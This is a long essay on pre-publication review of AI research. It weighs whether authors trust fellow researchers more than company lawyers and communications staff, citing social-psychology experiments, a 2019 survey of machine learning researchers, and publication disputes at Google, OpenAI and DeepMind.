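A machine learning researcher at an AI company belongs to the field, to a team and to the company. A company lawyer shares only the company with that researcher. If the survey findings apply here, a researcher who identifies with the company would care whether the lawyer reviewed the paper fairly, and might accept a fair refusal. A researcher who sees the company as a temporary source of computing power would care mostly about getting the paper published.

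The comparison is inexact because the employees' ethnic groups were subgroups within the organisation, whereas machine learning spans many companies and universities and has its own rewards. A researcher whose company refuses to publish a paper can complain to sympathetic researchers elsewhere, and sometimes go to work with them. The surveys did not cover a group that competes with the organisation for members in this way.

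A reviewer from the same field can still count as an outsider. The "outsider" in the Berkeley experiments was a graduate student at another university. In most settings, a psychology student from Berkeley and one from Stanford would count as the same sort of person, but the researchers made the grader an outsider by drawing attention to the universities. The same might happen when an AI company brings in a reviewer from a rival laboratory. The authors could see a fellow researcher or a competitor, depending on what the company and the reviewer remind them of.

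Companies can influence which group people have in mind. Tyler (2009), in *Governing Pluralistic Societies*, describes two ways to strengthen attachment to a larger group, which are having members of its subgroups work towards a shared goal and having its authorities treat people fairly. Fair procedures also build legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to decide and ought to be obeyed. By this reasoning, a team is more likely to listen to a lawyer who opposes a paper if she has already helped them release a difficult one safely than if they meet her only when she refuses.

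Telling everyone that they are one big team may not be enough. In two experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, Huo and colleagues gave every participant bad news from a supervisor who attended the same university. In the first, 161 students did a word-recognition task, and a supervisor of the opposite sex told each of them that they had scored 47 points when they needed 50 to enter a lottery. With some students, the supervisor apologised, explained that the scoring had followed the rules and offered to discuss it. With the others, the supervisor admitted to having compared them with experts instead of other students, contrary to what the researchers had promised, and added "Tough luck."

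Before this, the researchers had drawn students' attention to their university, their gender or both. Students later rated their reaction to the decision from 1 to 9. Fair treatment raised the average rating from 4.92 to 6.63 when the researchers had emphasised both identities, from 5.52 to 6.10 when they had emphasised only the university, and from 5.94 to 6.52 when they had emphasised only gender. The last two increases were not statistically significant.

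A second experiment, with 78 women, compared a research team that recognised the importance of gender with one that dismissed it. Fair treatment again made a significant difference only when the team recognised gender's importance. Huo and Molina (2006) call this recognition "subgroup respect", meaning that an institution accepts and values the smaller groups within it. In an AI company, subgroup respect might mean treating publication as a normal part of a researcher's profession. A company that calls publication a favour to employees withholds that respect, even if it speaks warmly about the team.

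The finding needs confirmation, because in both experiments the broader test of whether the effect of treatment differed between the conditions was not statistically significant. The averages also offer little hope that shared membership will make a refusal easier to accept. In the first experiment, fairly treated students reacted about equally well in all three conditions. Treatment made more difference when the researchers had emphasised both identities, mainly because unfairly treated students then reacted worse. Huo and colleagues warn that such an authority may have more to lose by being unfair than to gain by being fair. A fellow researcher who joins a review committee would face the same risk.

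### Criticism from inside and outside

The studies so far concern how much people care about how they are treated. The most direct evidence on motives, the subject of Premise 2, comes from a different line of research. The psychologist Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues had Australians read critical remarks about Australia and varied only the speaker's nationality. Readers tolerated the remarks surprisingly well from another Australian but were much more defensive when they came from a foreigner. Hornsey named this the intergroup sensitivity effect and, according to the University of Queensland (2004), also found it among Queenslanders, Muslims and university students.

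Hornsey and Armin Imani (2004) tested whether people resist foreigners' criticism because they think foreigners don't know what they are talking about. They told some readers that the foreign critic had spent years living and working in Australia. Readers were just as defensive towards this critic as towards one who had never been there. Their reactions varied with how constructive they thought the critic meant to be, and the critic's perceived experience did not explain the difference. Rösler et al. (2021) also link this defensiveness to negative assumptions about the critic.

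The experiments suggest that knowing the field would help a reviewer make a better decision but would do little to convince authors that the reviewer meant well. This is a problem for a lawyer who has spent ten years among machine learning researchers and has learned to read their papers. It may be a bigger problem for a hazard specialist, whose claim to be heard rests on expertise.

A later paper, *Rules of engagement*, reports three experiments on public statements about the refugee crisis. Participants thought internal critics were more expert as well as more constructive. They may have assumed that insiders know more, so motives may be only part of the explanation. They also disapproved when members of their own group criticised other groups, so they seem to have been applying a general rule that criticism should come from within.

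The effect looks reasonably secure. FORRT's *Beyond motivated reasoning*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that Thürmer and McCrea (2021) considered most of the classic studies too small. They ran a larger, preregistered experiment and found the effect again. It was even larger among bystanders, who belonged to neither the critic's group nor the target's. Wounded pride can't explain the bystanders' reaction, so an AI company should not expect neutral colleagues to side with a lawyer who criticises a research team.

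The critics in these experiments faulted a whole nation or group, but a hazard reviewer usually objects to a paper. The research applies most clearly when a reviewer also faults the field, for example when a biosecurity expert tells a team that machine learning researchers publish too freely. A team has less cause to defend its profession when a reviewer asks it to cut two paragraphs.

### The insurer's doctor

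American health insurers often require approval before they will pay for a treatment. If an insurer refuses, the patient's doctor can ask for a call with a doctor who works for the insurer and try to change the decision. This is called a "peer-to-peer" call because both participants are doctors.

Doctors complain bitterly about the calls in which they defend a treatment to a health insurer's reviewer, even though the reviewer also has a medical degree. This suggests that a shared profession isn't enough to make a reviewer an insider. The reviewer may come from a different specialty, so a cancer surgeon may have to justify an operation to someone who has never performed one, and the insurer saves money if the refusal stands. In surveys by the American Medical Association, only a small minority of doctors have said that the insurer's "peer" usually has the right qualifications to judge the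 request.

That answer is more about ability than motives, and doctors get these calls only after a refusal, when they are already annoyed. But it still shows how little a shared title can achieve. The treating doctor seems to define "peer" more narrowly than the insurer does, as someone who treats the same kind of patient, and may also doubt that anyone the insurer pays can be one.

An AI company could repeat the insurer's mistake without bad intentions. To a protein-design team, a reviewer who works on text models might look like the doctor from the wrong specialty. A researcher who now enforces the company's publication policy full-time might look like the insurer's employee, even with an excellent publication record. Neither reviewer would get the benefit described in premise 2 unless the team recognised them as a colleague.

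### When membership replaces fairness

Some insiders get too much benefit of the doubt. In 2009 Johannes Ullrich, Oliver Christ and Rolf van Dick reported that people who identified strongly with a group supported leaders who were typical of it whether or not those leaders acted fairly. Dominic Abrams and colleagues later described a "transgression credit", in which people judged rule-breaking by their own group's leader more leniently than rule-breaking by an ordinary member or another group's leader.

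This need not contradict the Berkeley experiments, where an insider's carelessness hurt more, because the grader there was a stranger who shared only a university with the students. When someone's intentions are unclear, fair treatment is useful evidence of them. Followers who already feel sure that a leader is one of them and works for the group need that evidence less, and may excuse behaviour they would resent from a stranger.

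On a review committee, the credit would probably go to the most famous researcher, whose methods the authors use and whose approval they want. If she held a paper for six months after skimming it, junior authors might assume she had seen a danger they had missed. If she approved a dangerous paper, they would have even less reason to ask how carefully she had read it. The jealous colleague had to be courteous to get away with his delay, but a sufficiently admired reviewer might get away with one without being courteous.

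A company could mistake this deference for proof that its procedure works. Complaints would fall after it put well-known researchers on the committee, whether the reviews had improved or the authors had stopped checking them.

### How much trust a shared group buys

The Berkeley experiments also directly test premise 2, although Smith and colleagues designed them for another purpose. Students in the first experiment rated the grader on qualities such as honesty, reliability and conscientiousness. When she had marked carefully, she scored 5.33 as a Berkeley student and 5.03 as a Stanford student, which was not a significant difference. When she had been careless, she scored 3.28 as a Berkeley student and 3.80 as a Stanford student. In the second experiment, the supervisor's university made no significant difference to how honest, polite and reliable the students thought he was. Belonging to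 the same university as the students did not earn the authority a better rating for the same behaviour in either experiment.

Hornsey's critics did get more credit as insiders than outsiders did for saying the same thing. The task may explain the difference. People have little reason to wonder about the motives of someone marking a quiz, but more reason to wonder about those of someone criticizing their country. A refusal to publish falls between the two, probably closer to the criticism, because researchers whose papers are refused want to know what motivated the decision and often can't find out.

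Premise 2 is therefore plausible as a claim about authors' initial reactions. They will probably read a fellow researcher's objection more generously than a lawyer's, particularly when it reflects badly on their field. A fellow researcher may lose this advantage by reviewing carelessly, and one from a rival laboratory may never have it. The advantage should also be smaller when researchers identify with their company, because the lawyer is then a colleague too. Experiments on students and surveys of public employees cannot show how machine learning researchers divide their loyalties.

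## What machine learning researchers have said about the people who review their work

Machine learning researchers have given their views on review in one large survey and a handful of public complaints about Google and OpenAI. If premise 2 is right, the complaints should mostly concern lawyers and communications staff, and authors should get on better with reviewers who do research. But authors can also object to what a reviewer of any profession is protecting, or to how the reviewer reached the decision, and they often combine both objections with one about the reviewer's profession in the same email.

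### A survey of 524 researchers

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed machine learning researchers in September and October 2019 for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents had fewer citations than non-respondents and were more often doctoral students. Four-fifths worked in academia and about a third in industry, with some doing both, so most had probably never had a company lawyer delay a paper.

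For the survey's main question about trust, respondents rated how much they would trust an organisation to act in the public's best interests if it could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five organisations picked at random, so most organisations received roughly 100 to 130 ratings.

| Organisation | Average trust (0 to 3) |
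|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations, such as AAAI, an association of AI researchers | 2.12 |
| An intergovernmental AI research organisation, similar to the physics laboratory CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups | 1.89 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.35 |
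| Military of the country where the respondent does research | 0.83 |
| Facebook | 0.58 |

The scientific associations scored highest, but this doesn't show that respondents preferred fellow researchers, because AI researchers also made up much of the staff of DeepMind and OpenAI, which scored well below AAAI. Respondents presumably didn't doubt that DeepMind's staff understood machine learning. They more likely wondered what a company would do when its interests conflicted with the public's, in which case the scores mainly reflect how much respondents trusted each organization's motives, rather than its staff's profession.

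The military's low score is relevant to hazard specialists because some come from defence laboratories or intelligence agencies. Respondents working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56 in a separate survey. A biosecurity expert with a defence background might therefore reassure the public but worry the researchers whose work is under review.

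Zhang and colleagues also asked whether research institutions, including companies, should practise "pre-publication review". Of the 373 people asked, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) and a third disagreed. Support was higher among people who knew more about AI safety research or wanted institutions to give it more priority.

The respondents were agreeing to a discussion of the ethics of publishing any work with some chance of adverse impact. The lead and senior authors would take part, the discussion would last at least an hour, and it could lead to real decisions, such as leaving out part of the research. The definition doesn't mention who else would take part, so one respondent might have imagined a neighboring research group and another the legal department, and both could have given the same answer.

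The survey did not ask who should review papers. Its list of trusted and distrusted parties does not include lawyers, communications staff, hazard specialists, or fellow researchers as a group. The 59% figure is evidence that many researchers accept review in principle, but it can't support premise 2.

Zhang and colleagues also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Some 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, and almost as many said the same about results, but only 22% said so about the trained model. A reviewer who withholds a model may therefore meet less resistance from authors than one who changes how a paper reports its findings, even though releasing the model could be far more dangerous.

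More recent surveys do not fill the gap. The closest, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), surveyed roughly 2,400 researchers, focusing on participants in a large machine learning conference that year. It covers scientific peer review and whether conferences should make the process public. It also discusses an earlier survey across many disciplines, in which 46% of respondents thought publishing review reports would discourage reviewers from making strong criticisms. A company that made its hazard reviews public to win authors' trust might face the same problem.

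### Google's "sensitive topics" review

The public complaints come from people who were unhappy enough to speak and, in most cases, well known enough to find another job. Researchers who found a reviewer helpful, or who accepted a cut without fuss, seldom tell journalists. The complaints can therefore show what makes some authors angry, but not how common that anger is.

Google already checked its scientists' papers for problems such as disclosing trade secrets when it added another check in 2020, according to Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Three employees said the new policy began in June. It asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects including face analysis, sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation, biases in Google's own services, the oil industry, China,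 Israel, COVID-19, insurance and self-driving vehicles.

Most of these subjects could draw press attention to a company. Some, most obviously face analysis, could also lead to serious harm, but it is hard to see why a check designed around hazard would single out insurance. An internal page explained that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. That is a fair description of projects at a very large company, but it puts four different concerns into one review.

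Reuters found that Google asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. One paper was about recommendation systems, the software that chooses which videos or articles to show people. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they needn't hide the real challenges. The draft mentioned YouTube, which Google owns, and raised concerns about disinformation and unfair results. The published version removed the references to Google products and said that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness. It also did not credit Google's researchers, for reasons Reuters couldn't establish.

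Margaret Mitchell, who co-led a Google team studying the ethics of AI, told Reuters that the company had a serious censorship problem if it blocked work "on grounds that are not in line with high-quality peer review". Her complaint was about the grounds for blocking work, so it would apply equally to a fellow researcher who blocked a sound paper to protect a product. Reuters does not give the profession of the manager who wanted a positive tone.

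In these disputes at Google, authors wanted to describe dangers and the company wanted the dangers to sound less alarming. This is almost the reverse of the usual worry in hazard review, that authors will play down dangers in order to publish. Researchers who have been through this may reasonably distrust a lawyer who later tells them that their paper is too dangerous to release, because they have already seen the legal department treat talk of danger as something to remove.

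### The order to withdraw Timnit Gebru's paper

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, led the ethics team with Mitchell. In autumn 2020 she and Mitchell joined the linguist Emily Bender and several others in writing a survey of known problems with large language models, which learn to produce fluent text from enormous collections of writing. The problems included the energy needed to train the models and the prejudices they could pick up. Google used one of these models in its search engine.

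Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Gebru had told Google's communications department about her paper, and that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, also knew about it. The paper had passed an internal review and been submitted to a conference. In late November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in the research division, ordered Gebru to retract it or remove the names of Google staff. By Gebru's account, Kacholia told her that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, and gave her a week to comply.

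Kacholia sent a list of the paper's faults to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to her but not give it to her. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper. She then offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was secure. On the same day she wrote to an email list for women at Google's main AI laboratory, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices".

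Google rejected Gebru's offer and ended her employment immediately. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Besides her conditions, Google objected to her email, which it reportedly found inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Platformer published the text in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

Most of Gebru's requests concerned how the company had made its decision. She called the review opaque and irregular, and an open letter supporting her asked Dean and the others involved to explain the process to her team, as Fortune (2020) reported. She didn't know who the reviewers were, so she could hardly have objected to their profession. The review also didn't meet the standard that respondents to the 2019 survey had approved, because the people who judged the paper never sat down with its authors.

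Conference referees are usually anonymous too, so Gebru was asking for more than scientists normally get when she asked for names. But unlike researchers who submit to a conference, she had no assurance that she would receive written comments or that her reviewers were researchers in her field.

Her colleagues also objected that the reviewers seemed to be protecting the company. Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, describe a letter in which the ethics team insisted to Google's management that the team's research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests". The team also asked management to remove Kacholia from its chain of command because it had lost trust in her as a leader.

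Dean defended the decision on scientific grounds. In an email to staff, which he later put online according to MIT Technology Review (2020), he wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" and complained that it ignored relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. He described the reviewers in the email as a "cross functional team", meaning people from several departments, and maintained that the authors had not followed the proper approval process. At a staff meeting the following February, he criticised the use of data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" when more accurate figures were available, according to Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. Gebru replied that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the paper.

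Dean may have been right about the numbers. A fellow researcher is well placed to notice such an error, and the usual remedy is to correct the paragraph. Simonite found that many AI researchers could not see why missing citations should lead to withdrawal, and the conference's referees accepted the paper. Dean's defence addresses whether the paper had faults, but doesn't explain why Gebru had to hear about them secondhand or why she could not fix them.

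Google explained the secrecy by saying its managers feared that Gebru would spread their feedback around the company. She and the managers distrusted each other about equally, and she had already clashed with them over the company's treatment of women and Black employees. One researcher at Google told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm". Others there said that managers often objected to AI papers but that authors could usually resolve the objections, which made her case unusual even at Google.

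Gebru's case is a difficult one for premise 2 because the order came through research managers. Dean had spent two decades building large computer systems and working on machine learning, according to his Google Research profile, *Jeffrey Dean*. He had also co-founded the laboratory where Gebru worked. If technical standing made authors trust a reviewer's motives, few people at Google should have been trusted more readily. Instead he became the public face of the decision, and the ethics team demanded an apology from him.

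A defender of premise 2 has two replies. Dean and Kacholia may have been passing on a judgement made by product staff, since Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper. Or Gebru's team may have seen them mainly as managers rather than as peers, much as a cancer surgeon sees an insurer's doctor. When Gebru told Dean about the paper, he answered that the subject was "Definitely not my area of expertise".

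Both replies keep the premise but narrow it. A company could expect authors to trust reviewers with technical careers only if those reviewers also had expertise close to the paper's subject and did not appear responsible for the products it criticised.

Even review by close peers might not have been enough. Some people at Google suspected that rival responsible AI teams, which had closer ties to the product divisions, resented Gebru's group for moving into their area of work. This is only a rumour, but if it is true, the paper's hidden opponents included fellow researchers. Gebru also accused the company of reviewing her work differently because she is a Black woman, so a shared profession may have mattered little compared with the differences she saw.

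A company that angers one author can lose the goodwill of researchers it doesn't employ. Some computer scientists outside Google refused to referee the company's papers until it changed its position on Gebru, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). Lawyers could not have protested in this way. Conferences depend on volunteer referees, and Google was the largest contributor to AI research conferences.

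The dispute over Gebru's paper was about its quality and, by some accounts, about a heavily funded product. Nobody involved suggested that the paper would help a criminal or a hostile state. But the dispute shows how researchers react to an unexplained order from above, and they might well react the same way if the undisclosed reason were a real hazard.

### The lawyers' edits to Nicholas Carlini's paper

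Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher who studies the security of machine learning systems, made the clearest objection to lawyers as reviewers. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, he and his colleagues had found that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Google published the paper in December 2020, after researchers and reviewers had exchanged more than 100 emails.

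On 8 February 2021, Carlini wrote to hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. Reuters saw the email, which listed these changes:

- "concerns" became "considerations";
- "dangers" became "risks";
- the words "breach" and "sensitive" came out, along with references to Google technology;
- the finding that the model leaked copyrighted content came out too.

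Carlini wrote that when "we as academics" call something worrying and a Google lawyer makes them soften it, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in". He drew a sharp line between insiders and outsiders, identifying himself as an academic although he worked for a company and treating the company's lawyer as an intruder. His statement fits premise 2 better than any other from a machine learning researcher in these disputes.

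Google disputed that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no problem with the topic but had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were used inaccurately. This explanation is plausible for part of the list. "Breach" has a meaning in privacy law, and a lawyer could reasonably object to a computer scientist using it loosely. The explanation is less plausible for "dangers", where a legal error is harder to see.

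The cut to the copyright finding is more serious, because it removed a result. A lawyer who expected authors and publishers to sue would want that sentence gone, while a novelist whose book was in the training data would want to read it. Carlini resented both the cut and the lawyers who made it. These objections are nearly the same, because the lawyers' job was to reduce the company's legal risk.

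His email doesn't show whether the reviewer's profession mattered by itself. Showing that would require a case in which a fellow researcher asked for the same changes for the same reasons. The closest case is the recommendation paper, where a manager asked for a gentler tone and researchers complained about that too.

Research on procedural justice suggests that people accept a decision more easily when they have had a chance to speak. These authors had many chances, judging by the number of emails, but they complied without accepting the decision. They let the edited version go out, and two months later one of them denounced it to hundreds of people.

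The edits Carlini reported concerned how bad the findings sounded and whom they might embarrass, and none would have made an attack harder. The paper described how to extract private information from a model, so a hazard reviewer would have had reason to ask whether the makers of other models should be warned before publication and whether the paper needed to include the full method.

### Google's promised reforms

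Google's research managers tried to win back trust at a staff meeting on 19 February 2021. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, announced a questionnaire, due by the end of June, that would assess each project's risks and help scientists through the reviews. Most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean admitted that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing". He had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a research director and Cambridge professor, to clarify the rules. Reuters reported that Ghahramani told the meeting the company had to get comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research.

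These promises addressed complaints about how the company made decisions, and a clearer procedure run by a respected scientist is roughly in line with the research on fair process. The promises left open whether the company's lawyers could still rewrite a finding.

Google also put Marian Croak, an engineer known for her work on internet audio, in charge of its teams studying responsible AI, and Kacholia would no longer oversee the ethics researchers, according to Fortune (2021). Before the dispute, Croak had told Gebru that the paper sounded interesting and had asked for a copy. But Alex Hanna, a member of the ethics team, called the appointment "a betrayal" because the company had made it behind the team's back, as Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work* recounts.

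Google fired Mitchell on the day of the staff meeting. It accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company, and she replied that she had acted to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity. Whether or not the firing was justified, it made that a bad day to ask researchers for trust. The following month, a group of Google employees urged Congress to strengthen protection for whistleblowers in AI research, according to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*.

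Little is public about how the questionnaire worked in practice. A Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from in-house lawyers, product teams and others with relevant expertise. If that is accurate, Google responded to a revolt over its lawyers' edits by involving its lawyers more. It may have had the sensible aim of using early advice to prevent fights just before publication, but that would not have reassured authors who distrusted the lawyers' motives.

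Two years later, the restrictions were about competition and had little to do with sensitive topics. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Dean, himself a distinguished researcher, told his staff to hold off on sharing their work outside the company. He had previously run his department like a university, encouraging people to publish as much as they could, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

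### Miles Brundage and the rules he helped write

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a research scientist on its policy team and later as an adviser on how ready the company and the world were for much more powerful AI. His doctorate is in the social study of science and technology, so he was more a peer of OpenAI's policy staff than of its engineers. He left in October 2024, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish.

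Brundage is unusually mild about OpenAI's publication rules in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He had not always agreed with how OpenAI reviewed publications, but he thought it reasonable for companies to have some limits and had helped write several versions of the policy. Still, he wrote that "the constraints have become too much" for him. Because OpenAI was so well known, he said, people reviewed its output "from so many different angles" that he could not publish on every topic he cared about.

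He objects to how much the rules restricted him, and perhaps to the number of people he had to satisfy. He doesn't blame the reviewers' profession or accuse them of bad motives. He also doesn't describe a paper that they stopped, so readers can't tell whether any of the limits concerned hazards.

Of the public cases, this one comes closest to what defenders of review by fellow researchers hope for. A researcher had helped make the rules, and when he left he still granted that the company was entitled to have them. The rules had what the procedural justice literature calls legitimacy, but they didn't keep him at the company. A researcher can consider a refusal legitimate and still go elsewhere to publish.

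Brundage may have softened his account, because he was writing a public farewell to an employer he still recommended to others. OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment. He also gave a reason for leaving that was unrelated to the people reviewing him. He wanted to be less biased, and found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day. A colleague who stayed to review papers would presumably have the same difficulty.

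### Carlini leaves DeepMind

By 2025 Google had merged its main AI laboratory into DeepMind, and Carlini had lost patience. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) says that approval for papers had become considerably harder to get over several years. He blames DeepMind's leadership and explicitly exempts his colleagues and day-to-day managers, who he writes were "fantastic" and had supported him in every way possible.

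Four years after complaining about lawyers, Carlini complained about the leaders of DeepMind, a research laboratory whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had shared a Nobel Prize for its work on proteins. These leaders could follow a technical argument as well as anyone, but according to Carlini, they did not share his view of publication.

He thinks research on the security and flaws of machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn and little time. He also wants scientific papers to be free of "the puff of a PR release" and "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief", a complaint he also made in 2021. He still considers lawyers and publicists the wrong people to shape a paper, but he holds the leadership responsible for letting them, or at least for running a process that produced papers of that kind. He does not say who reviewed his work at DeepMind.

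His praise for his colleagues and direct managers gives some support to premise 2, since he trusted the researchers closest to him. But they were on his side of the argument and did not have to refuse his papers. He might have thought less of them if they had refused.

Carlini is also not a neutral witness on hazard, because he works out how to attack AI systems and his papers can show other people how to do it. Openness often helps defenders in computer security, but a careful hazard specialist could disagree with his default of openness in particular cases. If that specialist held back a paper for good reasons, Carlini could still object on the basis of his principles.

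He says that while he remained at the company, he could write his papers only because he was willing "to just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". This bears on premise 3, that acceptance brings compliance and candour, because an eminent researcher who rejected the company's reasons treated its rules as an obstacle. He doesn't mention hiding anything from reviewers, so his account is evidence about compliance but not candour. He also admits that being able to leave an otherwise excellent job over such a disagreement was a privilege, which less famous authors do not have.

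Carlini then joined Anthropic, another AI company. He said he expected better treatment there because he had spent more than twenty hours talking to its staff, from founders to junior researchers, and they seemed to share his ideas about publishing security work. He acknowledged that he had received some special treatment and that he did not completely trust any company. He cared less about people's job titles than about whether they had the right aims and a process that made it easy to act on them.

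### DeepMind's six-month embargo

A month after Carlini's announcement, the Financial Times reported complaints from DeepMind scientists about the company's tougher vetting of papers. DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people told the newspaper that researchers also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

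The scientists' complaints did not depend on the professions of those staff members, which the excerpt does not identify. They objected to what the rules protected. Three former researchers said DeepMind was especially reluctant to share ideas that competitors could use. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the papers on the transformer, the 2017 Google design behind today's language models. The scientists also found the new process bureaucratic, but a faster process with the same purpose would still have kept the transformer papers private.

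DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field. The company has an obvious business case, since it pays for the research and its 2017 publication helped create its competitors. Scientists who had joined an open laboratory had reason to feel that the terms had changed, but a company can protect its trade secrets without acting in bad faith.

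If DeepMind held back a dangerous paper for six months and told its authors the true reason, some of them would probably still assume that the company was worried about competition from OpenAI. Scientists who distrust commercial delays could also come to distrust delays that protect the public.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) presents figures from Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, observed that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research.

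The rules probably put some people off, but these figures can't show how many. Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers from rivals, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. A former engineer complained that people who thought they had joined a research laboratory "were asked to build products for Google", which someone could dislike just as much under the old publication policy.

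In August 2026, Dean left Google to start a company, and Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman and handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer. Nolan reports no change in the publication rules.

A quarter of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, more than to any other company. Carlini says Anthropic publishes its safety research but not its work on training the best models. A security researcher might therefore move there to publish more, while someone who had hoped to publish an advance as important as the transformer would be about as restricted as before.

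## What legal and communications staff can judge, and whose interests they serve

Researchers who resent a lawyer's edits, as Carlini did at Google, still need someone to tell them whether publication is legal. Few of them know much privacy, export-control or liability law, and few have seen a newspaper turn a cautious abstract into a frightening headline. Legal and communications staff know about the law and the press, and they have a kind of independence that fellow researchers lack, because they gain no scientific credit when a paper comes out.

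### What they would add to the protein-design case

In the protein-design case, the lawyer might find a problem that the team had not considered a hazard. Suppose the team had tested its method on antibody sequences from patients at a partner hospital. The lawyer would check what the patients had agreed to. She would also have reason to ask whether anyone could recover the patients' data from the trained model, because Carlini and his colleagues had shown that language models can reproduce parts of their training data.

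Export-control law restricts the transfer of some goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. American rules generally exempt research once it is public, but they can apply to an unpublished method. If the company withheld the paper and then shared the method with a partner abroad, it might need a licence. The researchers could easily assume that withholding the paper was the cautious choice and not check whether a licence was needed.

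The lawyer would also worry about the authors' admission that someone could misuse their method. A good lawyer would ask what the team had done about the danger instead of just deleting the admission, because a company that knew of a danger usually looks better in court if it took reasonable precautions. The lawyer might ask whether the team had warned the companies that screen DNA orders, and whether anyone had tested if the method restores the knowledge that the model's developers left out. A hazard specialist would ask much the same questions.

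The best case for letting lawyers edit drafts is in the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which two American business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, filed in support of Meta. They argue that lawyers catch imprecise language, such as one employee's speculation presented as the company's conclusion. If the protein team wrote that its method "lets anyone design toxins" after trying it on three harmless proteins, a lawyer would improve the paper by asking for the evidence.

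Communications staff know how a paper will look to people who read only the title. An appendix on toxin-like sequences might interest thirty specialists, but a press release about cheap toxin design would reach people who would never have looked for the appendix. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. A press officer could reduce it by suggesting a duller title or by not issuing a press release. Either would burden the authors much less than a six-month delay.

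Legal and communications staff would have to ask the authors or a specialist whether a paper's method works, and whether an attacker could carry it out in the laboratory. They are not neutral either, even though publication does nothing for their careers. A lawyer who clears a paper that leads to a lawsuit will have to explain the decision, while a needless refusal may upset only the authors.

### Harm to the public and harm to the company

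Legal and communications staff are most likely to stop a dangerous paper when it would also hurt the company. The table sorts papers by whether publishing them could help someone cause serious harm and whether it would embarrass the company or expose it to legal claims. The examples are invented.

| | Embarrassing to the company | Not embarrassing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Instructions for getting the company's own chatbot to help make a nerve agent | A cheap way to retrain any protein-design model, presented as an advance in medicine |
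| Harmless | A study finding that the company's hiring software favours men | A more accurate way to forecast rainfall |

"Harmless" describes the effect of publication. The hiring software may well harm the women it rejects, but publishing the study would help them.

The lawyer and the press officer would both want to stop publication of the chatbot instructions, and they would be right. But they are likely to err by keeping too much secret. They might not warn other companies whose chatbots may have the same weakness, because that would mean admitting that their own company's chatbot has it.

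Legal and communications staff would be too willing to publish the retraining method. The press officer would see a favourable story about antibodies. The lawyer might do slightly better, because she has to consider foreseeable injuries under negligence law. But if nobody could trace an attack back to the paper, the company would face little legal risk, and she would have little reason to object on its behalf.

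They would make the opposite mistake with the hiring study, by blocking it or softening it until very little of its substance was left. They should have no trouble with the rainfall paper, although an anxious lawyer might delay it.

Telling the lawyers to be stricter would therefore not fix the review. They would probably block more papers like the hiring study and still approve the retraining method.

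Edits can also make a paper less embarrassing without making it less dangerous. If the lawyer deletes the protein team's sentence about misuse, readers can still use the training recipe. A hazard specialist would be more likely to remove the recipe and keep the sentence about misuse.

### Overstated legal risk

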